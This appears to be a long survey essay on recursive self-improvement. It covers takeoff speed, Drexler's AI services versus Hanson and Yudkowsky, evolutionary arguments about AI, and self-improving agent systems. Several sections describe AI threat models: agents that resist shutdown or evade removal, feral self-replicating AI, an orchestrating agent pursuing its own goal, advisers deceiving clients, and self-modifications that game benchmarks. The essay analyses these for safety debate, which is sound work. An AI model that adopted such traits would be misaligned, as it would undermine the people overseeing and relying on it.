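Software progress reduces the compute that experiments need. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can run twice as many experiments on models at that level. Automation would then increase both labour and the number of experiments, which undermines the assumption that the number of experiments stays fixed. But it would not increase the number of experiments near the frontier, since a company would use the same method to make its largest models more capable.

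Forethought answers that near-frontier experiments can't be essential. For a decade, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments possible has fallen sharply, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is evidence for Forethought's view, but Gundlach and colleagues' work weakens it. If measured efficiency rose because companies used a few algorithms at larger scale, it would have kept rising even while new discoveries became rarer.

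The evidence is mixed on whether small models predict what will work in large ones. Most of the recent changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined seemed to help about as much at every size they tested. A small model is enough to judge these changes, but they matter least. By contrast, the Transformer's advantage looked modest in small models and grew with scale. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) likewise reports that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate. Many ideas also look good in small models but fail in large ones, according to Alex Paino, who worked on training OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

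The evidence on how much better-chosen experiments would speed up progress is little more than expert opinion. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Their median answer was six times. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes testing this directly by randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much they discover. Only a few companies could afford to run this test at the scale that matters.

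### From better models to wider use

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, focus on what happens outside the laboratory. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly without being treated as a separate species. They divide the rise of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, building a new language model is invention, using it in a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion.

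Each stage has its own delays. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* emphasise that a high test score does not show that a product built on the model is useful. However capable the model, a law firm might also have to retrain its staff, change how it checks work and decide who is liable for mistakes.

This argument is strong for the economy but weaker for AI research, because a company that builds a better research agent can use it the same day without having to persuade customers. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore treats faster improvement in models and faster change in society as separate questions, and expects barriers mainly to social change. Forethought doubts that even social change would take long. It guesses that, in competitive industries, AI would learn to automate most work within a year of a software intelligence explosion, because firms that did not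 adopt it would struggle against rivals that had.

Cunningham and colleagues describe one way that research could accelerate without growth in the wider economy doing the same. AI might improve very quickly at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the answer, but slowly at the less well-defined tasks that make up much paid work.

### What to expect if the bottlenecks hold

Gradual progress could still be fast. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed to reach a given capability already falls about tenfold a year, with a likely range of 2-fold to 50-fold, and automation could speed up that decline for a time. After that, progress would depend mainly on how fast companies could add chips and data.

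The two sides' estimates are closer than their arguments suggest. Forethought gives a 10 to 40 percent chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware. Epoch AI, which leans towards the view that bottlenecks are strong, gives about 15 percent for a similar jump.

The companies with the most chips would benefit most. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for models trained on very little compute, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than chips did. At the frontier, the gain was thousands-fold. A leading company would keep its lead by continuing to outspend its rivals, because its software alone would not extend that lead. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* says two or three laboratories are already forming an oligopoly, but it expects no fast takeoff. Firms that own scarce data would also have bargaining power.

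If better algorithms require more compute, limits on chips or energy would slow software progress too, and governments would have more influence over the pace than in a software intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor go further, arguing in a passage quoted in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that keeping AI under control "does not require drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs". This claim would be hard to justify if bottlenecks still allowed even a moderately large speed-up in research. At six times the present pace, a regulator that now takes a year to respond to a new capability would have to respond in two months to keep up.

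## The case for a distributed industry of specialised AI services

AI research could become fast without putting one system or company far ahead of the rest. The engineer Eric Drexler and the economist Robin Hanson both expect many systems to share the work. Drexler thinks a collection of limited AI services can take over research without any of them improving itself. Hanson thinks progress consists mostly of small innovations that firms trade and copy, so the whole economy speeds up together.

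### Research as a collection of services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes AI systems in terms of the services they provide to people. A service performs a particular task, such as translating a document, with limited resources and in a limited time. Drexler expects the range of services to become comprehensive because it includes services that develop new ones. When a customer wants something that no existing system can do, these development services build a system that can. Together, the services could do anything that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do. AGI usually means one system that handles nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. In a 2018 EA Global talk on the same ideas, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler described AI agents as useful products of this technology, not as its centre.

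If AI can gradually take over all human tasks, it can gradually take over AI research, which is made up of human tasks. No single system has to do all of them, because inventing a training algorithm, writing a benchmark and designing a chip are different jobs that are only loosely connected. By 2017 programs could already search for better network designs and training procedures, though people had to define what to search through. Each improvement adds to a common stock of tools that the next round of research uses.

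If people dropped out of this process entirely, it would be recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, even though no system would rewrite itself. The AI researcher Richard Ngo notes in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that Drexler had made a similar proposal for nanotechnology, favouring factories that build with atomic precision over tiny machines that copy themselves.

### Why developers would automate piece by piece

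An AI system that could redesign itself into something far more capable would first have to be good at designing AI. Drexler points out that its developers could use this skill before the system had the wider abilities it would need to seize control. They would naturally apply it to particular research tasks. Putting the whole process inside one self-modifying agent would only add to their work, because they would still need every component but would find it harder to test components separately, reuse good ones or compare rival versions.

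Developing AI services separately from using them has advantages. A translation program does not need the machinery for building translation programs. A maker of self-driving cars can pool millions of miles of driving experience a day and use it to train a better version for the whole fleet. Each released version can also stay fixed, so customers run the same system that the testers examined.

### High ability without long-range goals

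Many AI safety researchers worry that a very capable AI would pursue a long-term goal and therefore try to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Drexler replies that doing a task extremely well does not require such a goal. A superb translation system might need knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it would use that knowledge only to translate. Making the system faster and more accurate would narrow its focus further, because any computing used for other purposes would be wasted. Drexler argues that well-optimised components would therefore have no spare capacity for planning world domination.

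Drexler divides even engineering design among several services, though it looks like a harder case because it involves talking to people, understanding the world and making plans. One service discusses with the client what to build, and another turns the answer into a technical specification. Others generate candidate designs, simulate them and score them, and people then decide whether to build anything.

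An adviser could still manipulate the people it advises. To address this, Drexler proposes that developers score each plan by what it would achieve if followed, rather than by the actual result. Suppose a plan is worth 10 points if the client follows it, and the chance of that is 50 percent with an honest description and 90 percent with a misleading one. The expected results are then 5 and 9, so a developer who rewards results encourages deception. Under Drexler's scoring, both descriptions earn 10 and the system gains nothing by misleading anyone. Drexler concedes that companies competing for customers may prefer the persuasive adviser anyway.

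### Where people keep the decisions

Drexler distinguishes three ways for people to be involved in research: participating in it, guiding it by setting goals and judging results, and monitoring it for danger. Only participation has to slow the work down. Automated systems could develop better algorithms at full speed while people watched and decided where to apply the algorithms. Applications that affect the world directly would need much more human guidance, but finding out what people want is part of building a useful product.

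Competition will still lead people to hand some decisions to machines. A person cannot react fast enough to direct a missile defence system or trade shares in milliseconds. Drexler expects people to keep strategic decisions, where errors do more harm and speed matters less. The United States, for example, planned its nuclear strategy over decades, even though the plans allow for an immediate response. When a leader is in a hurry, an AI that could make an excellent decision could instead offer excellent options, and the leader could pick one quickly.

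This argument works best when leaders can tell good options from bad ones. If they cannot improve on the AI's recommendation, choosing among its options gives them little real control. Ngo expects companies in that position to ask why they still need a human chief executive.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on sudden jumps

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2008 whether one AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's prediction of a "fast, local increase in capability", which would take weeks or hours and produce an AI far smarter than anything else around. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something more like the agricultural or industrial revolution, with each invention providing a starting point for others, as gears did for steam engines and steam engines for railways. The result could still be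 dramatic, since Hanson had earlier calculated that the world economy might double within months once computers could do skilled human work.

The disagreement depends on how "lumpy" innovation is, meaning how much of the total gain comes from a few large steps. Hanson argues in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) that very lumpy advances are rare, and that a single project rarely keeps a powerful technology secret for long.

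Secrecy matters as much as the size of each improvement. Suppose, for example, that nine AI firms each find improvements worth 1 percent a month, while a tenth finds 2 percent.

| What the firms do | Leader's advantage after three years |
|---|---|
| All keep their discoveries secret | 43% |
| All copy each other after three months | 3% |
| The leader copies the others but keeps its own discoveries secret | 98% |

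When all ten firms copy each other, they each improve by about 12 percent a month, so the industry moves quickly and no firm gets far ahead. But if a leader learns from its rivals and they learn nothing from it, it can pull far ahead through small innovations alone.

Yudkowsky replied that a machine able to improve its own intelligence would break with the history Hanson relied on. There are also reasons to expect a jump without self-improvement. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes an argument from human evolution: chimpanzees share 95 percent of human DNA but have nothing like human abilities, which "lightly suggests" that general intelligence has a threshold. One evolutionary case cannot show where a threshold would lie for AI, or whether only one developer would cross it.

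Yudkowsky also asked what could change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending", if Hanson dismissed each impressive system as too narrow to count. Hanson's *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* gives two measurable warning signs: two big jumps in a row, and an unusual concentration of citations on a few papers in AI research.

### Would one system do the work better?

Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) applies the same idea to tasks. Drexler's industry needs tasks that developers can divide efficiently among separate systems. Economists ask a similar question about why firms make some things and buy others. A firm does better to make what it must coordinate closely with its main decisions or cannot easily specify in a contract. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson compares the fear of one giant AI to the prediction by Marx and Engels that capitalism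 would end in a few giant monopolies.

However, AI might change that balance. Firms leave many decisions to local staff because they know things that head office does not. If AI can record and process such knowledge centrally, large organisations lose one of their main disadvantages.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a more technical objection in a LessWrong summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*. In computer vision and language processing, training one network on a whole task had worked better than combining separately designed parts. Shah expected services to come first, because they need less computing power, but thought a single general system would eventually outperform them at most tasks.

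Ngo adds that many tasks do not divide neatly. Reviewing Drexler's ideas required an overall impression of them that kept changing as Ngo wrote, and it is unclear how one service could hold that impression while another wrote the essay. People also use much the same mental abilities for most of their work. If different AI services also need much the same abilities, developers may save effort by building those abilities once, in one system.

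In emails to Shah, Drexler answered that a single agent looks simpler only because its mechanism is hidden. Hanson likewise argued that even the best learned systems had a lot of structure and that much broader ones would need more. A reader of Shah's summary suggested a compromise in which services for translation, typing correction and sorting text would share one language model and help to train it. Shah thought this possible but expected the shared model to become harder to interpret.

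### Would the services add up to an agent?

Even if separate services become dominant, something has to combine them. Ngo argues that a system assigning work to all the others would need broad knowledge and the ability to follow complex plans for a long time. It might then use the other services to pursue a goal of its own. The computer engineer Wei Dai asked Shah why someone could not connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and give the second access to the internet.

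Shah replied that such a system would have no built-in lasting goal, since its behaviour would depend on what people asked for. People could also inspect each plan before the system carried it out. That is an advantage, but checking takes time. Hanson quotes an estimate by the blogger Peter McCluskey that human checks on each part of a project to cure cancer might delay the cure by hours or perhaps months. A developer in a close race might skip the checks.

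Drexler accepts that no clear line separates safe services from dangerous agents, and that advanced services would make such agents easier to build. He expects someone to build AGI unless others prevent it, but hopes that services for security and testing will be strong enough by then to contain it. Wei Dai doubted there would be time to prepare, since people could start assembling an agent as soon as the necessary services existed.

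### How the predictions have held up

By late 2026 a few companies were running a small number of general models as thousands of agents with separate tasks. Shah and Ngo were right that broad ability would come from general models. The same model can translate a contract, write research code and criticise an experiment, so developers no longer need to design a separate system for each. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that language models had significantly weakened the argument that a general agent must be more complex than a collection of services.

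Drexler predicted more accurately how companies would automate research. They have handed it to AI task by task, while people have moved from writing code towards describing tasks and judging results. At Anthropic, Claude was leading about a quarter of this work by August 2026. Models help build their successors by writing code and grading data, without having to rewrite themselves.

Drexler expected different AI systems to divide the work between them, but it is now largely divided between copies of one system, which receive different instructions and tools. This weakens one of his safeguards, which is that competing systems catch each other's errors. Drexler considers diversity essential to independent checks, and copies of the same model may all miss the same mistake.

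Hanson's record is also mixed. His *Foom Update* (2022) observed that the best AI systems were not much better than the second and third best, and several companies still compete at the frontier. No small system has overtaken the rest of the world within weeks. But Hanson also wrote that recent systems had done "basically zero" self-improvement, which is no longer true at companies whose models do much of the research. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks far too cautious.

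Innovation has come in larger steps than Hanson's argument suggests. Most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for came from two advances, the Transformer and the better rule for dividing compute. Researchers at Google and its subsidiary DeepMind published both, and rivals adopted them, so neither advance produced a runaway leader. Frontier developers now publish less about their methods, so this copying is weak evidence that rivals will keep up in future. No one has yet tested Yudkowsky's prediction about AI that can do all the research itself.

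### Fast progress with many suppliers

This view is compatible with very rapid progress. Drexler sees no obvious limit to the pace of automated research and warns that crime, accidents and economic disruption could arrive sooner than people expect. If Hanson is right that improvements spread quickly between firms, much of the acceleration should appear across the economy, and people would get more warning from growth figures than in Davidson's forecast.

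Many firms could supply the services, but Drexler does not claim that they will. Rapidly improving private tools could open wide gaps between competitors and leave one leader with the strongest abilities. Hanson would directly reduce the advantages of size, for example by changing rules that tax trade between firms but not within them, or that impose the same fixed costs on small and large firms.

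The connections between services matter most for control. Developers can limit what information each service receives, what it remembers and how much computing it uses, even if nobody understands its inner workings. Drexler therefore worries more about how people will use AI than about what AI will choose to do. This view becomes harder to maintain if a company lets one AI assign work to all its other agents and gives it a broad, lasting goal such as maximising profit. The company would then have combined separate services into much the kind of agent that Drexler thought nobody would need to build.

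## The case that competition acts on AI as natural selection acts on organisms

Drexler and Hanson expect many AI systems to compete for work, and other writers ask how that competition will change the systems. If the versions that spread fastest become the basis for later ones, AI may acquire whatever traits help it spread, including some that nobody wanted.

### The conditions for natural selection

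The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. Individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble the earlier ones they come from, and some variants must spread faster than others. None of this requires genes. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI will meet all three conditions. Models, the code around them and their training data all seem to do so already:

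| | Variation | Inheritance | Differences in reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Developers release many versions, and users adapt them | New versions often start from old parameters or learn from old models' answers | People run some versions far more than others, and developers retire the rest |
| Code around models | Programmers and AI agents write rival versions | Each version keeps most of the last one | People copy and extend the versions that work best |
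| Training data | Developers choose, filter and generate different collections | Text written by one model can help train the next | Developers reuse some collections, and popular text appears online many times |

Training data is the least obvious case. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on an emotional and hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) reports that a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.1. A pattern of behaviour can therefore pass between models that share no parameters.

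These conditions are easy to meet, though, and Hendrycks points out that web browsers meet them too. Internet Explorer lost its users to faster and safer rivals, and Microsoft built its replacement on the same technology as Google's Chrome. In that case, competition spread traits that users wanted. Lewontin's conditions imply that some traits will become more common, but they don't determine which ones.

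### How fast a trait spreads

The Price equation, published by George Price in 1970, divides the change in a trait's average into two parts. One part comes from some variants spreading faster than others. The other comes from the trait changing as it passes from each version to its successor. In symbols:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + E(w × Δz) ÷ w̄

Here z is the amount of the trait in a version, and z̄ is its average across all versions in use. The growth factor w is the number of copies next month for each copy now, and w̄ is its average. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which is positive if versions with more of the trait tend to grow faster. E is an average over all versions, and Δz is the change in the trait from a version to its successor.

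Imagine two families of models that start with equal use, with family A growing 10 percent a month faster than family B. After n months A has 1.1^n times as much use as B, so its share is 1.1^n ÷ (1 + 1.1^n):

| Months | Share of family A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 6 | 64% |
| 12 | 76% |
| 24 | 91% |
| 36 | 97% |

The result is the same whether A grows faster because it is more accurate, because it flatters its users or because customers find it hard to switch off. A trait can spread even if it doesn't help A grow. If A is popular only because it is cheap, but it also flatters people, flattery becomes more common.

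The second part of the equation shows how developers can counteract this. If A has a flattery score of 60 and B has a score of 40, A's faster growth raises the average from 50 to about 50.5 in the first month. If both developers also retrain their models that month and lower each score by one point, the average instead falls to about 49.5. Much of the dispute about AI evolution is over which of these effects will be larger.

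Selection also weakens as variety disappears. A's share rises by 2.4 percentage points in the first month but by only 0.8 in the twenty-fifth, because B's remaining share is small. If a few very similar models did most of the world's work, competition would have less to select from.

### From Butler to Hendrycks

The idea is almost as old as Darwin's theory. In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the English novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines "will hold the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants" and that people would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich quote this passage in *The Selfish Machine?* and observe that many early predictions treated evolution as a climb towards perfection, with machines as the next step, though natural selection has no such direction.

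According to Lo and Zhao's *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), J. Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin had suggested by 1991 that artificial organisms might take over the direction of their own evolution from people. Evolution would then be far faster than in biology, because design would replace random variation and each generation could pass on what it had learned.

Hendrycks does not need evolution to aim at anything. The argument runs as follows:

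1. Companies, armies and individuals will adapt AI agents to different purposes, so agents will vary.
2. Developers will base new agents on old ones, and some agents will spread faster than others. Natural selection will therefore act on them.
3. Competition will push companies to give agents broader goals and less supervision. Those that refuse will fall behind.
4. Some harmful traits will help agents spread. An agent told to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. An agent that is hard to shut down will outlast one that is easy to shut down.
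5. In nature, altruism survives mainly between relatives or where others return the favour. Very capable AI will gain little from helping people.
6. The most influential agents will therefore tend to be selfish, even if some developers build safe ones.

"Selfish" here means that an agent's behavior spreads its own traits at others' expense, whatever its motive. A parasite does this without intending anything.

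The first two steps are sound, but the fourth needs evidence that harmful traits really do help AI spread. Hendrycks relies largely on the history of the field. IBM's chess program Deep Blue followed rules that people could inspect, and developers later gave up that clarity for the greater ability of deep learning. This shows that developers will sacrifice understanding for performance, but not that their customers will choose agents that work against them.

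### Losing influence without selfish machines

Kulveit and colleagues reach a similarly bleak conclusion without assuming that any AI system is selfish. They argue that selection acts on companies, governments and ideas.

The argument starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on people. A government that relies on its citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers has reasons to educate them and keep their support. If AI does the work, those reasons weaken and strikes lose their force. Where an industry already profits from something harmful, such as addictive media, AI will help it do more of it.

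Losses in one area then lead to losses in another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more of them. Managers and officials who resist replacing people lose their positions to rivals who don't. Ideas change in a similar way. An ideology that ruined its followers used to disappear along with them, but one that AI systems spread could last without healthy human followers. In the worst case, people could no longer afford the land and energy they need to live.

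The first steps of this argument are plausible, but the conclusion requires people to keep losing influence for a long time without reversing the trend. Voters could tax AI profits and share the proceeds while they still had power. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this might keep people rich, but think people would still make a shrinking share of important decisions. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), accounts of this kind assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. A war, a chip shortage or a political backlash could interrupt that progress.

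### Where the analogy fails

Engineers change an AI model because they expect the change to help, whereas biological mutations arise regardless of what an organism needs. Boudry and Friederich note that design also allows large leaps, while natural selection works mostly through small variations.

AI also inherits what it learns, because copying a trained model copies its skills, whereas a blacksmith's children are not born with the strong arms he developed at work. Lo and Zhao compare three mathematical models of adaptation after a change in the environment. In the Darwinian model, behaviour is fixed at birth and only selection changes the population, so adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour starts out rare. In the Lamarckian model, named after the pre-Darwinian naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, individuals also learn and pass on what they learned. In the third model,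 agents create several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. If learning works well enough, the Lamarckian population adapts faster than the Darwinian one, and the agents in the third model adapt fastest.

Developers can also recombine parts at will. A company can add a rival's training method to its own model, whereas a horse cannot acquire a bird's wings. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection is weaker when improvements pass freely between lineages. In the earlier example, B's developer could copy whatever made A cheaper and leave out the flattery. B would then stop falling behind, and the flattery would stop spreading.

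Most importantly, people choose which AI systems to copy. Boudry and Friederich build their main objection on this point.

### Livestock or wildlife

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but point out that dogs and cattle do too. An animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction. Many dog breeds are gentle because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. This is selection in Lewontin's sense, yet it produced nearly the opposite of selfishness. AI companies likewise decide which models to develop and release, and they have good reason to reject ones that deceive their users.

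Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since people breed fighting dogs and could likewise develop lethal military AI. But the danger would then come from what the developers wanted. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human control. Software can evolve this way. In Tierra, an experiment in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, parasitic programs emerged without anyone designing them.

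The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think such conditions may be close. Their 2026 paper, whose abstract the Living Library reprints in *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without people setting the criteria. They doubt that the comparison with livestock is reassuring. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes their reasons and answers them.

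One objection is that nobody controls the whole process, because anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model. Even if its developer selected for obedience, a social media platform might select for engagement and a criminal for the ability to evade filters. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still selective breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners with different tastes produced many different breeds, and he argues that similar variety among the people selecting AI makes it less likely that all AI will converge on one dangerous type.

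Müller and colleagues also argue that farmers select for traits such as milk yield, which don't help a cow escape, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which lets people control other species. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed people without becoming harder to control. This comparison is weak because a chess program only chooses moves on a board, while an AI agent may have access to a company's computers and money.

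The strongest reply to Boudry and Friederich is that competition also selects among the breeders, who here are the AI developers. If close supervision makes a developer grow 10 percent a month more slowly than its rival, then by the earlier arithmetic its share falls from half to 9 percent in two years, even though both developers chose freely at every step. Hendrycks relies on this mechanism, as do Kulveit and colleagues. It can defeat the intentions of people who remain formally in charge.

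The traits that competition favours in AI depend on what customers and governments reward. Boudry cites evidence that models have scored better on alignment tests over time as companies competed. Commercial pressure can favour safety when failures are visible and harm the company responsible. It offers much less protection against faults that customers cannot see or harms to other people.

The two sides still disagree about how urgent the problem is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying protection against serious or irreversible damage. They also warn that imperfect attempts to remove feral AI would favour the versions best at evading removal, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus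 software, but his *What Does AI Want?* supports the proposal by Müller and colleagues to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

### Selection as an engineering method

AI researchers also use selection deliberately. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, starts with a working program and an automatic way to score it. Language models propose changes, a computer runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the basis for further changes.

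Schmid reports in *Recursive Self-Improvement* that AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices, which are grids of numbers, using 48 separate multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The usual method takes 64, and one that the mathematician Volker Strassen found in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve also made one piece of the code that trains Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster. The effect on a whole training run is smaller. If that piece took up a tenth of the running time, the run would finish about 2 percent sooner.

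The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), built by the Japanese company Sakana AI and researchers at the University of British Columbia, applies the method to an agent's own code. It takes its name partly from an earlier proposal for a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are rarely practical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead. It picks an agent from its archive, has a language model rewrite the agent's code, and tests the result on programming problems. Viable new agents join the archive, so a later round can return to an approach that did not look best at first.

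Sakana AI reports that its Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its original score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, with a gain of 30 percentage points. The same year, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison raised an agent's score on part of a similar test from 17 to 53 percent by letting it edit its own code (*A Self-Improving Coding Agent*). Boudry counts the Darwin Gödel Machine's development as breeding, because people chose the tests that decided which agents survived.

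Coding ability is only a rough guide to research ability, so Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected for research ability itself in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. Their system, AIDE², rewrites an agent that trains models, improves algorithms and redesigns other agents. Every version gets the same budget, so none can score higher just by using more resources. Each version receives one set of scores while it works, but AIDE² keeps or discards it based on its results on hidden data.

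In eight days without human help, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. Its best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco AI's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The original agent always built on its best attempt so far, while the final agent pursued several approaches at once. The final agent also worked from short summaries instead of the full record of past attempts, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on some tests. It matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks, including one in weather forecasting, which the tasks used for selection did not cover. It also cheated less on a separate set of tasks, although nobody had selected for that.

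Throughout the eight days, the engineers' agent proposed the rewrites and the improved agents did not, so the loop was less recursive than it may seem. Srikanth and colleagues then tested whether an improved agent was also better at improving agents. The version from step 47 proposed the rewrites in three runs, and the engineers' agent did so in three others. The final grades averaged 0.780 and 0.782, respectively, and the researchers call the result inconclusive. The underlying language models also stayed the same. AIDE² shows that selection can improve the code around a model, but there is no evidence yet that each improvement makes the next one easier.

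Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field, describes ELITE, a later system that makes more use of recombination. ELITE merges compatible parts of several rewritten agents instead of testing each one fully and keeping the best. It raised a coding agent's score on a harder version of SWE-bench from 60.0 to 85.6 percent. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7 percent but took almost nine times as long.

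### Why a good automatic test is the limiting part

Matrix multiplication suits this method because a computer can check the answer exactly and count the steps. Most research questions have no such test, and where one exists, running it can be the main expense. Huxiu cites an estimate that checking accounts for 75 to 94 percent of the cost of self-improvement loops. At 75 percent, a model that proposed ideas for free would lower the total cost by only a quarter.

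Choosing rewrites by test score also favors lucky ones. If a system tests 99 rewrites that don't change performance, and scores are typically off by one point, the best rewrite will probably appear about 2.5 points better than it is. If the system keeps it, every later version starts from a false improvement. Repeating the test reduces this risk but takes more resources.

A fixed test also stops being useful once an agent solves every problem in it, because no later version can score higher, however much better it is. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes how self-improving agents slow down or stall once they have learned everything a fixed test can measure. One remedy is to improve the tests along with the agents, but someone then has to make sure the new tests still measure the right thing.

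An agent with a high score may not be the best one to build on, either. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports a mismatch between how well agents code and how much they can improve themselves, and proposes judging an agent by the scores of its descendants. This measures long-term value better but takes longer.

The most serious problem is a test that rewards the wrong thing. In Lo and Zhao's model, individuals choose between two actions, only one of which succeeds in any generation. If the first succeeds 70 percent of the time, the population grows fastest in the long run when 70 percent of its members choose it. If the test wrongly rewards an even split, agents that try more variants reach that split sooner, and their scores rise as they approach it. But the population then grows about 8 percent less per generation than it could, and more searching doesn't help until someone corrects the test.

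Sakana AI has seen this in practice, with changes that AI systems make to themselves passing benchmarks but failing in real use. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that existing systems can retain useful changes but have not shown reliably accelerating improvement. It identifies the quality of feedback as a central constraint.

### What selection implies for speed, industry and control

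If selection drives progress, AI will improve fastest where tests are quick and accurate. AIDE² completed about one rewrite every two hours, while a frontier model can take months to train. The code around models could therefore evolve much faster than the models. In Lo and Zhao's model, trying more variants always speeds up adaptation, but on hard problems the benefit approaches a ceiling.

A family of AI models that kept even a small growth advantage would dominate the industry within a few years. Copying between rivals would slow this down, and customers with different needs could keep several families in use, as dog owners with different needs keep many breeds.

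The main implication for human control is that one careful developer cannot secure a good outcome alone, because less careful rivals may grow faster. Rules that bind all developers would remove that advantage. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to measure how able an AI system is to evolve and to restrict its copying once it passes a threshold. Such a rule could help against feral agents, but it would not stop people from gradually handing over their work and decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues believe nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent that.

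Researchers could test the breeding argument by tracking traits such as flattery and resistance to shutdown in the most widely used models. If those traits became rarer even as competition intensified, developers would seem to be in control, as breeders are. If the traits became more common despite developers' efforts to remove them, Hendrycks's argument would be much stronger.

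## How much AI research machines do today

All four views depend on how much of the research AI can already do, and the evidence seems to conflict. AI companies report that their models write most of their code, run experiments and sometimes outperform the companies' own researchers. But when outsiders had similar models carry out whole research projects alone, the results fell far short of human work.

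### Code and output at Anthropic

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase in May. Before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The company counted only the lines it could trace to Claude, and its tracing has gaps. Some of the remaining lines came from programs that generate code automatically, so people probably wrote well under a fifth.

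OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reported a similar share in April, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, though his figure also included code that a model wrote jointly with a person.

The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. The overstatement could be large. If Claude wrote 80 percent of the code, as the company also reports, it wrote 6.4 times as much per engineer as an engineer added in 2024. At most about a sixth of that can have replaced code people would otherwise have written, and the rest is extra.

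Some of the extra code is valuable. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But companies usually put work off because other work matters more, so the extra code is likely to be worth less per line than the code people would have written first.

A staff poll came closer to measuring useful output. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, which they could use before its release, compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on without AI, which leaves out most of the extra tasks they took on because they had it. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because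 people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models' capabilities and risks, found that a different staff survey, in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. The poll of 130 people is larger than many such surveys, but a bigger sample does not correct a mistake that most respondents share.

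Claude has also become better at open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer does not know in advance what the answer will look like. Its success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged whether each session had succeeded, so this figure depends on how well Claude can assess its own work. In one case, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting after another and found the cause in about two hours, while a person would normally have taken two or three days.

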